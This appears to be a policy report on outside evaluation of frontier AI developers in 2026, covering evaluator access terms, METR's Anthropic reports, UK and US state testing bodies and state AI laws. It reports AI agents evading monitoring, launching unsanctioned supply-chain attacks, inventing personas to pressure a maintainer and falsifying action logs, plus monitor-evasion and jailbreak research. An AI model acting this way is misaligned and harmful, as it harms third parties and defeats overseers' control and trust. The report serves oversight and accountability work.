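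Her objection about employees was that colleagues help an investigator find blind spots, she argued, because they mention things the investigator did not know to ask about. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If somebody not on the list approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a complaint about a manager might well not approach them at all.

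OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the company was opening some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

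This reply has some merit. The assessors will see far more than ordinary users, and four organisations with different skills may examine a wider range of problems than one. OpenAI also had good reason to be careful about access to its systems after the year's security incidents. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's terms and its promise. METR had published its proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic had already shown that a frontier developer could give outsiders the tools an employee has.

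Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He also concluded that the programme does not meet the pledge, though he welcomed OpenAI's choice of credible partners and its decision to invite them voluntarily.

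Mother Jones went further and questioned whether the assessments were really independent, since OpenAI influences who does the work, what they see and whom they meet. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) This is a good criticism of the investigation stage but a less convincing one of the conclusions, because Transluce has editorial control of its report and OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

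### One bad finding under different terms

An invented case illustrates the practical effect of these terms. Suppose evaluators discover that R, an unreleased research model, switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 4,000 internal tasks. They trace the behaviour to a confidential training method. An engineer then tells them that a manager saw the first alerts a month earlier and let the training continue.

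If METR found this at Anthropic, the public would probably learn most of it, because Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, such as R's behaviour, or company practices, such as the manager's decision. METR might not be able to name the training method, depending on what the redaction categories cover, but it could say that Anthropic had removed something relevant and argue that the removal was unjustified.

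The exception for legal privilege could cause more trouble. If Anthropic's lawyers had led the inquiry into the ignored alerts, many of its records might be privileged, and METR could not see them. Companies have ordinary reasons to involve lawyers after an incident, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic would do so to keep METR out. METR would still be free to tell readers that it had been unable to see the inquiry.

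An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier would need permission to publish any of this. The company would know about R and might well fix the problem, but the public would have to rely on the company to approve an embarrassing report.

At OpenAI, Apollo could publish the conclusion that R had subverted its monitoring, since that is what Apollo is there to investigate. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, which might include the figure of 12 in 4,000 as well as the training method. Readers would then know that the behaviour had occurred, but perhaps not whether it was rare or common. Apollo could explain how the redactions affected readers' ability to judge.

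The manager's decision is different because Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo has access to monitoring systems, so it might find the original alerts and a record of who dismissed them. If it found no such record and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer could be mistaken or have a grudge. But OpenAI could also have protected itself by asking Apollo to print its denial next to the claim.

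Under Transluce's terms, the public would learn nothing about R. Transluce may examine an internal-only model but can't publish results about it, though it could publish the same finding about a model that OpenAI had already released. It would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The findings might still change what the company did, especially since that board can overrule the executives.

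This restriction removes one of the main benefits of working inside a developer, which is being able to examine models that outsiders can't reach. If Transluce had been at OpenAI on these terms in July, it could not have published results about the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may worry that such results would show competitors what its future products can do. Delaying publication by a few months or leaving out capability scores would address much of that worry.

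### The first results from deep access

On 5 November, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They are the closest thing to early results from an embedded evaluation, although Anthropic says the work began before its embedded programme and is separate from it. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR worked with internal data and unreleased models' benchmark scores, and interviewed staff.

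METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and thought that AI itself accounted for most of the change.

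Employees' own estimates of their productivity were weaker evidence. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. These estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people often misjudge their own productivity. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed during the assessment.

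The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the company's public statements with its private ones. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In its August report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the pace of the company's research.

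The private version of that report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Cotra, commenting on her colleagues' work, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

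When the threshold is two and the finding is 1.97, much can depend on wording. Anthropic's public statement was probably defensible as a literal description of its best estimate, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than the company's own experts had. No outsider could have known this without reading both versions. METR was able to disclose the difference publicly even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market later that month, which is good evidence that deep access can reveal unwelcome facts.

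METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but most of the evidence behind its conclusions remained private. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal", and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

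Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to reproduce it, which would make the danger worse. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public with the least evidence about what METR found most worrying. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the removed material and say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

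The October terms might have produced a fuller report, because they allow redactions only in defined categories, rather than of anything non-public. The causes of faster research don't obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture. But the published list of categories may be incomplete, so it is hard to say how much more METR could have printed. Its first report under the new terms will be a better test of whether the redaction rights are as narrow as Anthropic described.

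### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, which promises independent evaluation in general terms. Google and Meta had already opened unreleased systems to outsiders in METR's four-company pilot early in the year. It is unclear whether any of the three has since agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, or on what terms.

Google DeepMind and xAI (by then part of SpaceXAI) supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but supporting a slowdown is easier than letting an outside critic work inside the company. If the companies with the weakest safety records don't admit embedded evaluators, the public will learn most about the developers that were already the most willing to be examined.

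## State evaluation bodies without a legal right of access

Since May 2026, Google DeepMind and xAI have had agreements that let CAISI, the evaluation centre in the US Commerce Department, test their models before release. Britain's AISI has similar arrangements. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither depends on a developer's money, and both can use classified knowledge in their tests. But they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

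### Two bodies of very different size

AISI is a research directorate of the UK government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, reports that it has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

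CAISI receives about $10 million a year, which is about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety assessments.

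By October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits a late-September executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. There is no sign that the center gained new powers with the new name.

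The people in charge of CAISI may be changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials later told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence.

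Neither body can order a company to delay a release. If AISI concluded the day before a release that the model was too dangerous, it could warn the developer, ministers and the intelligence agencies, but it could not stop the launch. It might also not understand why the model was dangerous, because developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models. In the United States, the power to stop a release exists, as the Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 showed in June, but CAISI does not hold it.

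It is less clear how freely the two bodies can publish. Both evaluated GPT-5, whose evaluators generally needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, but outsiders can't tell whether the two bodies had negotiated better terms.

AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. In May, a New York Times reporter watched its staff get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Withholding the name protects the public until the developer has fixed the fault, but it also leaves customers not knowing whether they use that chatbot.

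### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release evaluations and other research. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI can also assess models after release, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The government had also renegotiated CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect new directives from the Commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

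Specialists from other government agencies can join the tests through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A private evaluator would struggle to bring together such a range of experts.

CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were not yet public. Developers do hand over unreleased models, then, but the count could include anything from a few days of automated questions to weeks of expert attacks. CAISI's $10 million budget also limits how deep the tests can go. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the budget would pay for between 17 and 33 a year if CAISI did nothing else.

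When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research. SSTI lists help with voluntary industry standards among CAISI's tasks. Like METR, CAISI therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. There is no public evidence that this is why CAISI stopped publishing, but its role as the industry's contact is in some tension with its role as an evaluator.

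Cybersecurity Dive calls the agreements a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews of AI as too burdensome. It reports that the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release, and that officials were also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September was voluntary.

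### From the model's arrival to the published result

AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra began long before OpenAI handed over the model. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their computers, helped review its security. AISI did not plant a route to the target, so a model had to find its own.

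OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI ran it without safeguards and told it to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, but not how to do it. AISI also tested two older OpenAI models on the same network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
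|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Most news reports gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, about a third of its median. Even the median is alarming for a network that took specialists five months to build and secure. AISI had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the models completed the test the first time the institute tried it.

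AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable in one respect, since the models might have performed better with better software around them, a larger budget or human guidance. But several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The fictional company had automated protection but no human security team, some Windows defences were off, and a network fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

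AISI shared its findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he spoke about human control of AI on Monday, 30 November. It published them the next day, and the NCSC told British organisations to review their risk assessments. A state tester can get new results to the head of government and the national cyber defence agency more easily than a private one can, whether or not the developer thinks anything needs to change.

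OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. The company replied that the public model had stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that customers who wanted broader cyber access had to pass an extra security review. AISI may have warned OpenAI privately before the launch, but the results became public too late to influence the release.

### What AISI found on GPT-6 Astra in September

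On 28 September, AISI published results from a different kind of test on GPT-6 Astra. It measured how often the model, without being asked, carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The attacks were simulated, and their targets were outside the scope of the model's task. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

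OpenAI had found the opposite when it replayed its employees' tasks, with fewer than half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. Socket, a security company, notes in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that even in that replay, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. Socket concludes that OpenAI's results are evidence that Astra behaves better in the settings OpenAI tested, but don't show that it will respect its limits everywhere.

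Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI's replay covered ordinary work for its own staff, in which a model seldom gains anything from attacking strangers, while AISI tested for one kind of attack with the filters off. OpenAI's figure is more useful to a customer who wants help with routine programming, and AISI's is more useful to someone deciding whether to give Astra a difficult security task and an internet connection. Without AISI's test, the public evidence would have favoured the conclusion that Astra was simply better behaved than Sol.

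AISI did not need to know how OpenAI had trained Astra to find this, but it did need a version without the filters.

### The access dispute of 2026

In the same month, AISI's access to new American models came into doubt. Some of the account is public, and some comes from unnamed sources in newspaper reports.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview | AISI published the results |
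| June | The US government restricted foreign use of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Public government action |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first | A newspaper report, supported by a letter from AISI |
| Before 3 September | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra | A statement from the Cabinet Office |
| By 24 September | The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them | Unnamed sources |
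| By 11 October | The White House restored AISI's access | A newspaper report |
| 12 October | AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister, on the record |
| 1 December | AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI and OpenAI |

In April AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Because Anthropic had not released the model to the public, governments and companies could read an outside assessment before most people could use the model.

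The Financial Times then reported in September that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch but had given it to comparable US organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. In a letter that supports part of this account, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

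The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. At that point, the Mythos 5.1 episode could have been an isolated decision by one company.

On 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold their models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that a senior US official, also unnamed, explained the request by saying that the companies are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had answered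 Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

The official's explanation, if accurate, makes the request look less like a sudden change. It also fits AISI's early access to Astra, because US testers could have finished with that model first. But it doesn't settle whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the government's request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the withholding to the White House's order. Reports published at the time do not establish this, and Anthropic might have decided on its own three weeks before Politico's story.

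According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

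In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. The December results show that OpenAI has since given AISI at least one unreleased model. It is unclear whether AISI has ever tested Mythos 5.1.

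### One government restricting another

AISI needs the developer's agreement, and in practice it may also need the US government's. The US government can use legal powers as well as influence. In June, its export restrictions cut off foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in July it lifted the controls on Fable 5. AISI had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, though it may never have lost it.

American officials have understandable reasons to want to test models first. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies and tests models with their safeguards removed. To those officials, giving it an unreleased model with strong cyber capabilities could look like giving a foreign government a weapon before anyone in the US had examined it. A short delay while US agencies finished their tests would do AISI little harm if the developer postponed the release until both had finished, but if the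 release went ahead on schedule, AISI would lose its chance to warn anyone beforehand.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, quoted by TNW, thinks the problem will get worse because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage saw the withholding of Mythos 5.1 from AISI as a loss for safety in general, because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. That seems right given their budgets. CAISI, the American body, has $10 million a year and AISI has eight times as much, so if only CAISI tests a model, the public gets less testing than the two governments have already paid for.

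If AISI lost its access, it could still test public versions of American models, and it could examine open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In a 2026 comparison, AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that relied on open models would therefore see a dangerous cyber ability some months after the leading developers had begun selling models that have it.

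### AISI's own incident

A state tester can also cause the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. An AI agent in a routine cyber test had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on the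 internet that later agents found and used.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, stopping all related evaluations and disabling its own staff's access to the most capable models. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The institute had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and it had no system to monitor the test as it ran. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

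The test also had mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond the agent's limits. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several that they couldn't, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI doesn't think its errors explain all of this behaviour, since an agent sometimes acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed.

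These failures closely resemble those at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same months. All three organisations gave capable agents a hard cyber task and did not monitor them closely enough. AISI had no product to sell or launch, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain the weak containment. AISI also knew about the risk, having published a benchmark in March that tests whether agents can escape their sandboxes. Moving a dangerous test from a company to a government makes the test more independent, but makes it safer only if the government has better controls.

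AISI told GitHub, where most of this happened, before publishing its mistakes, and it planned an independent review by METR. METR gets much of its own access from the developers whose models AISI had been testing, but it has no obvious reason to go easy on AISI. On 1 October AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and said some work remained. By then a developer could reasonably have asked for proof of those changes before giving AISI a stronger model without safeguards.

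In July, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week and had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote.

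This may just have been bad scheduling, and AISI was dealing with the aftermath of its incident at the time. But much of AISI's work is secret, and a developer can't be expected to supervise its own examiner. Members of Parliament are therefore among the few outsiders who can question AISI's staff about how they test, what they leave unpublished and what went wrong in July.

### Goodwill or a legal right

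Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that AISI has gained earlier and deeper access through goodwill than it would have through a law.

Some good evidence suggests that AISI's skill and contacts got it early access. It published results on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because the European Commission, not ENISA, has legal powers over developers.

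Developers have also voluntarily given AISI access that a legislator might not have thought to demand. They switch off their filters for it, and in July 2026 AISI reported on attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI systems. A law written in 2023 to guarantee access to "models before release" would probably have left those monitors out. The companies benefit too, because AISI shows them faults they can fix before criminals find them. This spring, for example, its staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

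A British law would also have limited power over American companies. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but it would find it much harder to make an American company hand over a model that it uses internally or offers only to selected partners. If the US government prohibited the transfer, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. A legal right of access would therefore have been little help to AISI against the export restrictions in June.

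A legal right of access might have helped more in September. If the White House only made a request, as Politico's sources say, a British legal duty would have given the companies a reason to refuse that request. Ministers would also have known whether Anthropic was breaking a rule by withholding Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic would probably have had to explain the decision. Under the voluntary arrangement, the public learned of the decision from a newspaper and still does not know the reason for it.

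The strongest evidence against relying on goodwill for access is that it failed for a model with relaxed safeguards and a narrow group of users, the kind a state might most want to examine. There is less evidence that AISI softens what it publishes for fear of losing access. It has reported unflattering results about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra after the supply-chain findings appeared. But outsiders would not see a finding that AISI chose to leave out.

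A law could set a minimum, for example that a developer must give AISI access to each frontier model 20 working days before selling it in Britain, and leave companies free to offer more. Their lawyers might then advise them to offer only the minimum. AISI would lose access where developers now offer much more than that, but would gain it from any developer that now offers nothing.

The American position is different because the US government already has ways to pressure the companies. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered Washington expanded early access to end the dispute over export controls. CAISI's agreements are formally voluntary, but a developer that refused to cooperate would have to consider what the Commerce Department might do next. Britain has no comparable leverage over American developers, so a legal right of access would help AISI more than CAISI.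 CAISI's more immediate problems are its small budget, its lack of a director and its silence since the summer.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access, support British testing firms, and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. This work would be useful, and a foreign government could not easily interrupt it. But AISI could not have told the prime minister in November what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a well-defended network unless OpenAI had given it the model.

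## What the law now requires of developers and lets regulators inspect

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. The state laws mainly require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model and order its developer to withdraw it from the market.

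### California's model and New York's version

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

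These large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach ten matters, such as thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer could arguably meet the outside assessment requirement by describing a plan to use very little of it.

The Act focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

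When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 does not give the office the power to test the model or see the evidence behind a summary.

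Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. It is largely the same law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to describe their approach "in detail" and to get the state's agreement to change the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and large developers will pay for it.

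In New York, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts, and doesn't have to include any evidence that the model is safe.

### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act copies most of California's law and adds an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

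The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

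The audit requirement gives an outsider a legal right to see internal evidence, access that METR and others have so far had to negotiate. But the auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the Act, which mostly means following its own framework. If the framework sets a threshold far too high and the developer follows it, the audit could find full compliance. The state also has no clear right to the complete report, because when officials ask for access, the developer may make the same redactions as in the public version.

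### What counts as an incident

In all three states, developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception

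California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face depends on these definitions. No deaths or injuries are known, so only the last category is likely to apply. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The incident was therefore probably reportable, although OpenAI could argue that small false entries did not show materially greater catastrophic risk. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI identified the victim, California would have required a report by 4 August, and a 72-hour rule would have required one by 23 July.

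The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified in any of the three states, because it caused no known injury and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. None of the three laws requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model has entered, though other laws may.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that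 it would have dismissed them anyway.

This part of the Act does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could not rely on it merely because they had spoken to an outside group. Tomek Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might be protected, depending on whom he warned and how serious he reasonably believed the danger was. OpenAI denies dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns.

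### The limit of a duty to follow one's own rules

Suppose two developers test similar models and find that each model raises novices' scores on a weapons-planning task by 15 percentage points. The first developer's framework forbids releasing a model that raises scores by more than 10 points. The second developer's framework commits it to "appropriate measures" if its executives consider the risk unacceptable. If both release their models with the same safeguards, the first has broken SB 53 and could pay a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied.

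Under a duty of this kind, regulators can therefore penalize a company more easily for breaking a promise than for making a weak one, which gives company lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording. However, an extremely vague document might not meet the requirement to describe how the company defines its thresholds, and customers or graders may think less of a company that publishes one. Even so, SB 53 does not let the state reject a threshold for being too high.

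A developer can also change its framework, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect. If that rule is part of the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53, the state can enforce it too.

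The duty still improves on the voluntary arrangement. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, it broke a promise that had no penalty attached. California could now sue a large developer that did the same there.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

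OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the wording as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that had both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently over long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that second ability, and it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had explained this interpretation in the safety documentation it published with the model.

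OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to carry out a damaging attack by itself. However, the independence condition makes the commitment much narrower, and OpenAI published its explanation only when it released the model. If its staff thought the text was unclear, they could have amended it first and given their reasons, so that outsiders could object before the decision was final.

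In practice, the company interprets its own framework first, and the attorney general can challenge that interpretation in court. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could publicise its complaint but could not get a ruling on it. It is unclear whether the attorney general investigated.

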